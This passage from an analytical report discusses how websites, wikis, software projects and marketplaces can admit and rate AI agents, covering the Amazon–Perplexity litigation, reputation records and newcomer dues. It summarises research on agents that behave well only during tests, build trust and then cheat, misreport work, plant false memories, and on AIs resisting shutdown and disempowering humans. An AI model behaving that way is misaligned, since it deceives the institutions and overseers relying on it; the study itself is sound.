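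Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon, even where users had allowed it into their accounts, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on August 4.

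The appeals judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. It covers only "access" under these hacking laws, on the facts presented so far. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

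On September 10, the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint, reported on September 21, that also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case is back in the district court. For now, Perplexity's assistant may shop on Amazon, but no court has decided whether Amazon's terms can keep it out.

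Amazon had also just begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Shopify, which runs online shops for other merchants, let the same Meta agent in. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) expects retailers to split according to how they make money. Retailers like Amazon want to keep human shoppers' attention because they can sell it to advertisers and use it to suggest extra purchases. Amazon objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, so even an agent that serves the shopper perfectly could cost it money. In the break-even rule,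 Amazon's gain G from a good agent would be small or negative, however large the customer's gain.

This makes Amazon's ban weak evidence that shopping agents behave badly. It also explains why appeals for transparency may not work. If a site plans to block every outside agent, an agent company gains nothing by labelling its agent. A site that wants labels has to offer something in return, such as access on stated conditions.

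Lawyers disagree about how much control sites should have. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in a brief to the appeals court that users operate the tool, and welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that ordinary people might break the law without realising it if sites could put up contractual barriers everywhere. But he also notes that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and thinks server owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

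### What stricter entry cost communities of people

None of these rules for agents has been in place long enough to show its lasting effects. The best evidence on strict admission comes from studies of people who edit wikis.

English Wikipedia had more than 51,000 active editors at its peak in 2007 and about 31,000 by the summer of 2013, according to Simonite's *The Decline of Wikipedia* (2013). It was losing newcomers in particular. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Editor Trends Study* (2011) found that nearly 40% of editors who joined before 2005 were still active a year later, compared with about 12–15% of those who joined after 2007.

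Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, looked for the cause. They sampled newcomers from different years and had people rate each newcomer's first edits, from vandalism to excellent work. The share of newcomers who meant well had been fairly steady since 2006, but established editors were rejecting more of these newcomers' work, often with software that let them undo an edit in seconds. Well-meaning newcomers whose first edits were rejected were less likely to stay. This is a correlation, and some of them might have left anyway. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) found similar patterns in hundreds of other wikis, so the result is probably not peculiar to Wikipedia.

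Hill and Shaw (2021), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied a much milder barrier. They compared contributions to 136 wikis before and after each one suddenly began to require an account to edit. New accounts rose slightly, but both good and bad contributions fell. The requirement stopped a large part of the low-quality editing, but the vast majority of the contributions it deterred were of higher quality, because there had been many more of those to begin with. People who already had accounts also contributed less.

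In the software example, a barrier had to stop more than three bad submissions for every good one it stopped to be worthwhile. The account requirement stopped fewer bad contributions than good ones. Mistakes have different consequences on a wiki, and one under constant attack might still benefit from the requirement, but the study gives a reason not to judge a barrier only by how much bad work it stops.

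Part of this applies directly to institutions that deal with agents. Rules such as vouching cover every newcomer, including people who have never used an agent, and these people will probably react much as wiki editors did. A ban on agents can also drive away people whom reviewers wrongly suspect of using one.

Rejection is likely to affect agents differently from human newcomers. An agent isn't discouraged when someone rejects its first edit, although its operator may send it elsewhere. Rejecting an agent also doesn't drive away a future volunteer in the way that rejecting a newcomer does. And Wikipedia's newcomers hadn't become worse while rejections rose, whereas the quality of one-time contributions to software projects did fall in 2025.

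Small barriers meant to discourage agents could leave an institution with fewer people and just as many agents. Creating an account or filling in a long form takes a person some time and patience but takes an agent almost none. Barriers that require something scarce for operators too, such as money or a member's reputation, avoid this problem.

### The case for each default

The case for an open default is strongest where an agent may have important information that the institution lacks. Security reports are the clearest example. Axios reported early in 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries in initial testing, and that the security company Aisle had used its agent to find three in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. If a project refuses a report because an agent wrote it, the flaw remains, and attackers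 running similar agents could find it.

Openness also protects the people whom agents serve. A public office that turns away a request because an agent sent it may deny someone a benefit they are entitled to. An institution that excludes agents also never sees how newer ones behave, so it may keep a rule based on the agents of two years ago.

One argument for a closed default is that the institution can often use agents itself. NumPy tells contributors that if its developers want to chat with a chatbot, "they can do so themselves". Likewise, a maintainer who wants an AI-written fix can ask for one, choose the instructions and check the result while the problem is fresh in mind. A fix from a stranger's agent then adds little except more to read. The stranger may have useful knowledge of a bug, but a person can convey that in a short report.

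Institutions with few reviewers also have to worry about the volume of submissions, and some have goals that agents' work doesn't serve. Matplotlib closes AI-generated pull requests on its "good first issues". It keeps those tasks for people who might become regular contributors, so even a perfect fix from an agent would defeat the purpose. Finally, an institution has reason to start closed and open up later, because starting open may cause harm that it can't undo. Shambaugh told the agent whose work he refused that Matplotlib's policies would change as AI becomes more capable and reliable.

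The case against admitting agents by default seems stronger for unsolicited code, to the extent that maintainers can run equally good agents themselves. This favours requiring a human to take responsibility for the code, which still lets outsiders use AI and is easier for newcomers than finding a sponsor. Sponsorship makes more sense for access that could do serious damage, such as the right to merge changes. The case for admitting agents is stronger for security reports, provided that the project can limit the time it spends on each one. Shops and public offices have a better reason than software projects to admit agents that act for identifiable customers or applicants, because refusing the agent may also mean refusing the person.

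One institution can use several of these rules at once. Matplotlib bars AI-generated work from its beginner tasks but accepts some AI-assisted work elsewhere. An institution that is unsure about agents could open one low-risk task to those that identify themselves as AI, promise not to penalize them for doing so, and compare their work with everyone else's.

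## Deciding whose record counts: the agent, its operator or its developer

Ghostty's list of denounced users and Wikipedia's block on TomWikiAssist both depend on a record of past conduct, and someone has to decide whose record it is. After the Matplotlib affair, the maintainers could have blamed the GitHub account, the combination of model and instructions behind it, the unknown operator, or the developer of the model. Banning the account would not have stopped the operator's next agent, and banning the model would have affected many operators who had nothing to do with the affair.

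### What a record has to do

A record can help an institution predict conduct, and it can deter misconduct. For either purpose, the record's bearer, meaning whoever or whatever it describes, must still exist at the next interaction. Prediction also requires past conduct to be a guide to later conduct, and deterrence requires the bearer to lose something when its record gets worse. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, that loss has to outweigh the value an agent could take from those who currently trust it.

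A record can help predict failures even when it can't deter them. For example, a garage that stops buying a brand of brake pad after two failures protects its customers, even though punishment has no effect on brake pads.

| Bearer | Does it last? | Does its past predict its conduct? | What does it lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named agent | As long as the operator keeps the name | While the operator leaves its parts alone | Nothing itself, but the operator loses a useful name |
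| Exact configuration | Until any part changes | Fairly well on similar tasks | Nothing |
| Operator | Yes, if someone has verified who it is | Fairly well, because the operator chooses and supervises the agents | Access, income and standing |
| Developer | Yes | Only for faults that agents on its models share | Customers, if institutions react |

### The case against rating agents

Hu and colleagues argue that a record of an AI agent can neither predict nor deter. They start from eight conditions that they think any reputation system needs:

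1. The party with the reputation keeps the same identity.
2. Its past behaviour predicts its later behaviour.
3. The same parties meet repeatedly.
4. Both the party and the community remember what happened.
5. Others can observe the party's behaviour or get reliable reports of it.
6. A worse reputation hurts it.
7. A new identity is expensive.
8. Others see what happens to offenders and learn from it.

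For the fifth condition, Hu and colleagues cite a result by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund that reputation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of knowing the other side's reputation exceeds c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, people must know it more than half the time.

Humans meet these conditions, in Hu and colleagues' view, because they have bodies that last, suffer and can't be easily duplicated. Language model agents differ in four ways. They have no fixed boundary, since an operator can swap their parts behind the same name, and one name may refer to a team of agents. They have no stable character. In one experiment Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. They have no lasting memory of their own, because use doesn't change the model's weights, and anyone who controls the agent's stored notes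 can wipe or edit them. Outsiders can tamper with the notes too, and one attack planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate. Finally, agents are not unique, because an operator can copy or delete one with almost no effort.

Hu and colleagues derive four failures from these differences. First, the institution can't identify the agent, because its name doesn't show which configuration is running. An operator can put a different configuration behind a trusted name, abandon a name with a bad record, or copy a trusted agent and run an altered version elsewhere. Second, the institution can't predict the agent's behavior, because the agent may change without notice or behave well only during tests. Third, a good score therefore creates unwarranted confidence. An agent could complete many small, harmless deals within hours and then cheat on a large one. Fourth, punishment achieves nothing, because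 the agent forgets it, an identical copy takes its place, and other agents don't learn from the example.

They conclude that agents "should not be trusted" and that institutions should monitor agents' actions as they happen instead of rating them. Institutions should also tie each agent's identity to its exact configuration, and automatically restrict or stop it when it departs from its declared behaviour.

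### How far the premises hold

An agent's parts can be replaced, but its record still reflects partly on whoever chooses them, usually the operator. Similarly, when a restaurant changes its chef but keeps its name, diners can still learn something from old reviews, because the owner who hired one good chef will probably look for another.

An agent without a stable character is harder to predict, but its record is still useful. Suppose 60% of all agents' submissions are sound, but one agent has a long record in which 90% are. If there is a chance s that the operator has changed the agent since it built that record, and a changed agent is only as good as the average, the expected share of sound submissions is 90% − 30% × s. A project that needs 75% can still rely on the record when s is as high as one-half. Hu and colleagues also cite a proof that for any behaviour a model is at all capable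 of, some prompt can trigger it, but the proof doesn't show how often operators use such prompts.

The calculation assumes that changes happen at random. An adversarial operator would make the change just when the agent gets access to something valuable, and an average over past submissions would not predict this.

Hu and colleagues are probably right that an agent without lasting memory can't learn from a ban, but its operator can. An operator who loses access to a project may rewrite the agent's instructions or start checking its work, and those changes last. A ban also protects the institution whether or not anyone learns from it, as long as the agent can't return.

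Easily made copies are the most serious problem, since they undermine any record attached to a name that is free to create. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that fake identities can manipulate every useful reputation system that treats all accounts symmetrically. Ghostty's system treats accounts differently, counting a recommendation only if it comes from someone the project already trusts. Hu and colleagues also concede that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable. Copying a well-regarded agent is less of a threat than they suggest, because the copy starts without a record under its new name. It benefits only if an institution mistakes it for the original or gives it credit for behaving similarly.

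The advice to watch and restrict agents fits the earlier finding that limiting what is at stake often does more good than judging the agent. Watching can't fully replace records, though, because a project can see which files an agent touches as it works but not whether the finished code will fail in a case nobody tested. Someone has to check the code, and a record helps them decide where to look first. Even Hu and colleagues' proposal keeps a form of reputation, since a change of configuration would trigger a "reputation reset".

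### Putting the record on the operator

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that corporations have reputations but no bodies. They reply that a corporation's reputation ultimately depends on people: shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. This explains corporate reputation well, but it also shows that something without a body can have a useful record if the people behind it suffer when the record gets worse. Many agents have an operator who would suffer in this way.

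Hu and colleagues argue that simply holding operators responsible works only at the first of three levels, where an identifiable operator runs the agent and can bear the consequences. At the second, agents delegate to other agents, and the person at the end of the chain takes the blame for things they barely understood or controlled. At the third, nobody is responsible, for example because another agent created the agent or because its owner abandoned it while it was still running. Hu and colleagues expect the internet to move towards the second and third levels, and point to agents on blockchains that already control their own funds.

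They don't measure how common each level is. The GitHub data described earlier suggest that the first is still the most common in software, since a single developer usually checked and merged the agent's code. At the second level, blaming the operator may be unfair, but their record can still be informative. If someone's agents have often caused trouble through long chains of delegation, their next agent probably will too. At the third level there is no operator to rate, so an institution can treat the agent as permanently new and never let it do anything high-stakes.

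So the argument is mostly convincing about agents' records but much less so about operators'. Hu and colleagues argue that even if models become more stable, better training addresses only the problem of character and leaves the other three. That matters less if the record belongs to the operator, who can have a record even if the agent has no memory or unique identity. More stable models would then make it easier for a careful operator to maintain a good record.

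A shared record across all of an operator's agents can also deter more cheating than separate records. Suppose an operator runs ten agents, and each one's continued access to a marketplace is worth 4 to the operator. One agent gets a chance to cheat a customer for a gain of 10. If only that agent loses access, the operator still gains 6 overall, whereas if all ten lose access, the operator loses 30 overall. But if all ten agents can cheat at the same moment, the operator gains 100 from cheating and loses only 40 in access. A marketplace therefore has to limit how much one operator's agents can take at once.

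The main practical difficulty, as in the Matplotlib case, is knowing who the operator is. A GitHub account doesn't prove who is behind it. An institution can require verification for risky access and accept anonymous agents for small tasks, but verification takes work, and operators may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

It can also be unclear whether a fault belongs on the record of the company that makes an agent or the customer who uses it. If Perplexity's shopping assistant handles passwords badly, every customer's copy probably does, so the fault belongs on Perplexity's record. If one customer uses the assistant to return stolen goods, the fault belongs on that customer's record. A shop that blamed Perplexity for both would punish honest customers, while a shop that blamed only customers would give Perplexity little reason to fix the software.

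### Shared models and shared blame

Agents from thousands of operators may run on the same model, so misconduct by one of them is evidence about the others. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the model or one operator's instructions caused the misconduct. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a fault that makes its agents misreport their work 30% of the time, and that without the fault they do so 5% of the time. Before any incident, an institution should expect misreporting in 7.5% of cases. After one incident, the chance that the model is faulty rises to 40%, and the expected rate of misreporting for a different operator's agent doubles to 15%. After a second incident involving an unrelated operator, the expected rate rises to 25%. A second incident from the same operator would be weaker evidence against the model, because that operator's instructions might explain both.

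However, refusing every agent that runs on the model has a drawback. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), by the economist Jean Tirole, studies how a group's reputation affects its members' conduct when outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly. In his 1993 working paper of the same title, Tirole models three kinds of people: those who always behave honestly, those who always cheat, and opportunists who cheat when they benefit from it. Outsiders decide whether to trust each person with an important task or assign a safer one.

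To apply this to operators who use the same model, suppose 40% always supervise their agents properly, 10% never do, and 50% do so only if it benefits them. Each period, newcomers replace a tenth of the operators. If an operator has ever misbehaved, the institution has a 50% chance of knowing it. Full access is worthwhile for the institution only if at least two-thirds of the operators who get it will behave.

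The same operators can produce either of two self-sustaining outcomes. If the opportunists behave, about 94% of operators with no known misconduct are good, so the institution gives them full access, and the opportunists have a reason to keep a clean record. At δ = 0.8, behaving is the better choice for them as long as misconduct gains them less per period than 40% of what full access adds. If the opportunists misbehave, only about 55% of operators with no known misconduct are good, so the institution restricts everyone, and the opportunists gain nothing from behaving.

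Tirole also showed that a single bad period can permanently trap a group in the worse situation. People who have already cheated have less reason to stop, and their continued cheating casts suspicion on newcomers. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers find it isn't worth waiting for honesty to be rewarded, so they cheat too and cast suspicion on those who join after them. A short crackdown doesn't break this cycle. The result depends on assumptions, including that the other side can't tell how long someone has been in the group, and Tirole calls it an example rather than a general law.

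Better information can get an institution out of the worse situation. If the chance of knowing about past misconduct rose from 50% to 90% in the example above, about 78% of operators with a clean record would be good even if every opportunist misbehaved. The institution would then trust operators with a clean record, which would give opportunists a reason to keep one. So a project that has had trouble with one model could start all agents using that model on small tasks, but should let individual operators move on to larger ones quickly if they behave well. A permanent ban on the model would remove their incentive to do so.

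Developers can help because they sometimes know more than the institutions do. Tirole gives the example of a carmaker, whose buyers judge the brand because they don't know who built their car. The company can find out who did poor work and fire them. Similarly, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can connect complaints from several institutions to one operator and cut that operator off. It can do much less when operators have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

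A carmaker like Tirole's that has lost its good name may have to replace its whole workforce at once, including the honest workers. A developer can replace a model with a new version more cheaply. An institution should therefore give the developer some chance to show that the fault is fixed in the new version, but it shouldn't erase the developer's record with each release.

### Identifiers and records tied to a configuration

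Several proposals would give agents more durable identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) recommends limited experiments with identifiers, mainly where agents can have a large effect, such as when they make payments or contact real people. Chan and colleagues think a payment service could limit how many requests it accepts from agents without an identifier but should still serve them. Refusing them entirely would give these agents a reason to pass as human.

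According to Hu and colleagues, such an identifier could link to the operator, safety certificates and a history of incidents, and would resemble the registration number on an aircraft's tail. They object that changes to an aircraft leave physical traces and require new certification, whereas an operator can change an agent silently. The identifier would then show the agent's name, but not whether it is still the same agent. This is a fair objection to trusting an agent because of its number, but a much weaker one to using the number to find the operator.

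*AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific research. Each system gets a permanent number and a public page listing its name, type and published work, its underlying model and version, and its human operator. A journal could ask for the number when it receives a paper. The page lists the agent, operator and model separately, so a reader can connect an error to any of them. The page would be much less useful if operators could enter whatever they liked. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that identifiers need cryptography to stop others from forging them. It leaves open when identifiers should reveal the user and how to prevent attackers from using them to target particular people.

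Hu and colleagues would go further and bind the identifier to the agent's configuration. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would start a new evaluation. The most serious current effort, in their view, uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let an operator prove the configuration is unchanged without revealing it.

This would stop an operator from secretly putting a worse agent behind a good name. But many agents add to their memory every time they work, so under a strict rule they would never have a record. Even under a looser rule, an agent that makes ten submissions between monthly updates would never reach the 125 or so clean ones that the earlier example required. Its operator might also put off fixing a known fault to keep the record. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how fine-grained the binding should be.

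A better compromise may be to tie the agent's record only to the parts of its configuration that matter most, such as the model, the standing instructions and the permissions. When one of these changes, the institution could lower the agent's limits for a while but leave the operator's record intact. This method can't detect an agent that behaves well until a particular trigger appears, because the agent's configuration doesn't change.

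### A company run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes attaching the record to a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) points out that corporate law solved a similar problem for large businesses by giving them a registered name and identifiable assets.

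The proposal tries to solve two problems, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin identity" and "thick identity." The first is linking an agent's action to a responsible human, and the second is telling apart AI systems that pursue different goals. They think thick identity is necessary because operators can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree, they argue, the law should be able to punish the employee and not only Walmart, because the employee could have prevented the crime most easily.

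A sanction also has to reach the right AI system. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did. Similarly, banning one of seventeen copies working on the same task may achieve nothing, while punishing all copies of a model may affect many that have nothing to do with each other.

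With an A-corp, nobody would have to count the copies. Its owner would give a cryptographic key to a managing AI system, which could issue limited permissions to others. One copy might be allowed to inspect a network but not change it, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or shop would only need to check that the permission was valid and covered the request. The law would treat everything done with a valid permission as the A-corp's own action, so the A-corp could not blame a rogue subordinate. Investigators could follow the chain of permissions back to the A-corp and its owners, whose names would be public.

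Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from competition. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a managing system would have a reason to share control only with systems that share its goals. A-corps that gave control to systems with other goals would waste their resources and disappear. The survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals and would respond to the threat of damages.

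The proposal's case for traceable permissions is more convincing than its claim about competition. Traceable permissions rely on technology that businesses already use, and they would give an institution an owner to hold responsible. The claim about competition is a prediction about companies that would first have to exist in large numbers. It also assumes that the managing system has a reason to keep its resources. A system whose goal requires only one large theft would have no reason to keep the company afterwards, just as a player in the donation game has no reason to cooperate at the last meeting.

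Owners could also use the company to escape liability. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology, objects to legal personhood for AI partly because a firm could create an AI entity, have it take risks the firm wouldn't take itself, and let it fail. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they put into the company. They answer that courts can make owners pay more if they gave the A-corp too little money or used it for fraud, and that owners remain liable for wrongs they ordered. An institution could protect itself further by keeping each A-corp's record under its owner's name, so that the owner's next A-corp doesn't start with a clean record.

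### Giving AI systems something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers giving rights of their own to future AI systems that have roughly human abilities and could pursue their own goals and resist human control. It models humans and AIs as two players who can either attack or leave each other alone. Humans could attack by shutting the AIs down or retraining them, and AIs would attack by permanently disempowering humans. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack even though both would be better off if neither did.

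Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with punishment would add little because AIs already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be shut down arbitrarily wouldn't reliably help either. It would benefit AIs only at humans' expense, so AIs would doubt that humans would respect it for long. Such a right also works only for some payoffs. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obeying better for AIs than attacking, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they get when both sides leave each other alone.

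Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI agents the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. These rights would let AI agents and humans trade, for example computing power for a new vaccine. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce and gives each side 3 units of benefit. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have gained from a successful attack.

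That total doesn't account for the chance that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean more trades are necessary, but more trades aren't always enough. If each trade is followed by another with probability δ, trade is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999 it is worth 3,000, however patient the two sides are. Trade can fail even when δ is high enough. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual fear can sustain itself, much as permanent defection can in the donation game. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that the long-run benefits depend on humans still having something that AIs want to buy.

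Today's agents are far from the systems in this model, but the idea is relevant to the problem that Hu and colleagues raise. If an AI system owned property, an institution could deter it directly by threatening to take that property, without relying on an operator. The institution would still have to know which system it was dealing with. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player and leave open how to tell them apart. If a system that lost a lawsuit could keep operating through a copy, taking its property would deter it only if the copy lost the property too.

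## Setting the cost of entry when a banned agent can return under a new name

Keeping the record on the operator only helps if the institution knows who the operator is. Often it doesn't, and then the operator can get around a ban for the price of another account. To make bans matter, the institution has to make starting again expensive. This usually burdens honest newcomers too, because the institution can't tell them from a banned agent under a new name.

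Friedman and Resnick describe how this kind of suspicion affected an online support group for parents of premature babies, which had about 400 members. After someone deceived the group for months, members agreed to give a coordinator information showing that they were such parents, and the suspicious atmosphere put off some newcomers.

### Punishment when names are free

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs each period and play the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. After each period, a share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them, so a player can expect 1/α meetings. Everyone can look up what each name has done. But players can switch to a new name for free before any period, and nobody can then tell them from real newcomers. With a small probability ε, a player who means to cooperate defects by mistake, or the reverse.

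If nobody could change names, it would be enough to trust newcomers and defect for one period against anyone who has just misbehaved. Misbehaving raises a player's payoff by 1, and the punishment lowers it by 2 if the player is still around, so this policy works as long as no more than half the players leave each period. Friedman and Resnick prove that it still works when players make mistakes, provided that α, the share who leave each period, is below 0.3 and ε, the chance of a mistake, is below 0.1. The average payoff per meeting is then at least 1 − 2ε, where full cooperation yields 1.

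With free names, this policy fails for the same reason as tit-for-tat: an offender can return as a newcomer, and everyone cooperates again.

Players would gain nothing from a new name if everyone defected forever after anyone's first defection. Without mistakes, this threat sustains full cooperation, again as long as α is no more than one-half. But the first mistake ends cooperation permanently. In a population of 1,000 with an error rate of 1%, about ten players make a mistake each period, and only about one period in 23,000 has none. Shortening the collective punishment doesn't help, because another mistake happens before it ends. One malicious player could do the same damage deliberately, and Friedman and Resnick think somebody would do it for fun.

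### How dues restore the incentive

Dues make a new name less valuable than an old one with a good record. A veteran is a player whose current name has a history of following the rules. Veterans cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates but the veteran defects with probability q. A newcomer who follows these rules for one period becomes a veteran.

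Now consider a veteran who cheats and comes back under a new name. If the next partner is a veteran who charges dues, the offender gets −1 instead of 1 and so loses 2. If the next partner is a newcomer, the offender loses 1, because a veteran could have charged that newcomer dues. When mistakes are rare and the population is large, a share α of partners are newcomers. The average loss is then q(2 − α), and the offender bears it only if still present, which has probability 1 − α. Cheating gains 1, so cooperating is at least as good when

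q(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1.

The lowest sufficient q is therefore 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)). Each time a veteran charges dues, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the pair loses 1. This lowers the average payoff per meeting from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α).

| Share leaving each period (α) | Expected meetings | Chance that a veteran charges dues (q) | Average payoff per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
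| 0.1 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Over a lifetime, each player loses a net 1/(2 − α), which is between 0.5 and 0.6 in every row. Newcomers lose about twice that at first, but recover half of it later by charging other newcomers. The net loss is under 3% of what full cooperation would have brought for a player who can expect 20 meetings, and about 18% for one who can expect 3.3.

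### Why other rules of conduct can't do much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that, for α below 0.3, no equilibrium does substantially better than dues. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. No equilibrium can reach any given average payoff above 1 − α/(2 − α) if mistakes are rare enough and the population is large enough relative to the error rate.

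In the proof, a newcomer who cooperates gives up the 1 unit of payoff it could have gained by cheating, and will do so only if keeping its name is worth at least 1/(1 − α) more than starting over. At α = 0.1, this gap is 1.11. The gap exists only if some players defect against others, and each defection reduces the total payoff by 1. Veterans defecting against newcomers create the gap with the least loss of total payoff, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran.

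The last option is to impose dues on newcomers only after a period in which the population as a whole behaved badly. This hardly helps in a large population, because the number of mistakes varies so much from period to period that one more defection barely changes what newcomers can expect. Friedman and Resnick consider waiving dues after any period without a defection, but with 1,000 players and a 1% error rate, newcomers would almost never benefit.

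In a small, careful community, however, the same waiver would spare nearly every newcomer, because with ten members and an error rate of 0.1%, 99% of periods pass without a mistake.

The theorem assumes that names are free and that nobody verifies who is behind them. Fees, deposits and verified identifiers can do better because they change those assumptions.

### Agents that don't stay long

The dues get harder to set as players' lives get shorter. Extending the formula beyond the theorem's range gives a q of 1 at an α of about 0.38, or an expected life of 2.6 meetings. For shorter lives, one round of dues from every newcomer is no longer enough. Longer dues might still work if lives are only somewhat shorter, but they leave players little time to benefit from being veterans. Even permanent names require an expected life of at least two meetings.

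Many operators start an agent for a single task and then discard it. For such agents α, the share that leaves, is close to 1, so dues don't deter misconduct, and honest agents get nothing in return for them. But the same operator may return hundreds of times with new agents. If the institution can link those agents to one account, α becomes the share of operators who leave, which is probably much lower.

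Some operators also come only once, for example to report a single bug, so the threat of worse treatment later does not deter them. The institution needs a sanction it can still apply after they leave, such as keeping a deposit, or it has to limit the damage they can do.

### What dues cost an agent's operator

Dues can take the form of worse terms for newcomers. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending goods, but send them to established buyers at once. People trading cards for the game Magic made newcomers send their card first. A software project could review newcomers' work last or have them fix small bugs before they propose changes of their own, and a marketplace could hold a new seller's payments for longer.

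To deter misconduct, dues must be high enough that the expected cost of starting over at least matches what the operator gains. Suppose misconduct gains an operator $10, the institution catches half of it, and 80% of operators would want to continue afterwards. Starting over must cost at least $10/(0.5 × 0.8), or $25.

Dues in the form of work deter agents less than they deter people. Reproducing 20 bug reports might take a volunteer two evenings but an agent's operator almost no effort. The project would get some useful labour, but a banned operator could easily do the same work again under a new name. Waiting periods have a similar weakness, because an operator can register spare accounts months before needing them.

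*Credit and Anonymity* (Schneider and Taudien, 2024) studies dues for newcomers in lending. Borrowers can open any number of free accounts, and lenders see an account's history but not its owner. A new account can borrow only a little. Its limit rises as the borrower repays, and after a default it can never be used to borrow again. Borrowers repay because they would otherwise have to start over at the low limit.

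In this model, borrowers keep to one account even though a second would be free, because finding a lender takes time and using the second account means missing a chance to use the first. This reasoning doesn't apply well to agents, because an operator can build up many accounts at once. The model also assumes that borrowers can't improve an account's history by trading with themselves. A real marketplace has to enforce this by counting only deals with parties that the operator doesn't control.

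Schneider and Taudien also find that lenders can be too generous. If every lender offers the most a borrower would still be willing to repay, a good reputation loses all its value and lending collapses. Each lender ignores how its offer affects the value of reputation with other lenders. Software projects that share contributors may have a similar problem, because a project that gives every new account full access weakens the penalty of being banned from the others.

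### The alternatives to dues

| Remedy | What a banned operator faces under a new name | What honest newcomers give up | Does it deter an agent that won't return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | Another round of worse treatment | Good treatment at the start | No |
| Slow start | Another period of small dealings | Larger dealings that would have benefited both sides | No, but it limits the damage |
| Entry fee | Another fee | The fee | No |
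| Bond | Another deposit | The use of the money, and any deposit wrongly forfeited | Yes, if the institution can judge the act |
| One identifier per person | No second trusted name | The effort of proving who they are once | No |

Unlike an entry fee, a bond deters misconduct in an agent's last act because the operator can still lose the deposit. The operator has already paid the entry fee and can't get it back, however the agent behaves.

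### Starting with low stakes

Ghosh and Ray (1996), Kranton (1996) and Watson (1999) model partners who can leave each other at any time and find new partners who know nothing about their past. Cooperation can last if new relationships begin with some sacrifice, such as a period of small dealings, because someone who cheats then has to go through it again. In Watson's model, some players are trustworthy and others are not. According to Schneider and Taudien's summary, the trustworthy ones can sustain cooperation whatever they initially believe about each other, if they start small enough.

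Friedman and Resnick consider slow starts less efficient than dues because slow starts cause a larger combined loss for the same penalty to the newcomer. If an institution and a newcomer do no business for one round, each loses 1 in payoff, so taking 2 from the newcomer requires two rounds and a combined loss of 4. With dues, the newcomer loses 2 in one round and the institution gains 1, so the combined loss is 1.

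This comparison leaves out that a slow start limits what an adversarial agent can do in its first dealings, whereas a newcomer who has paid dues may immediately get access to something valuable. An institution that fears serious damage may reasonably accept the extra waste of a slow start.

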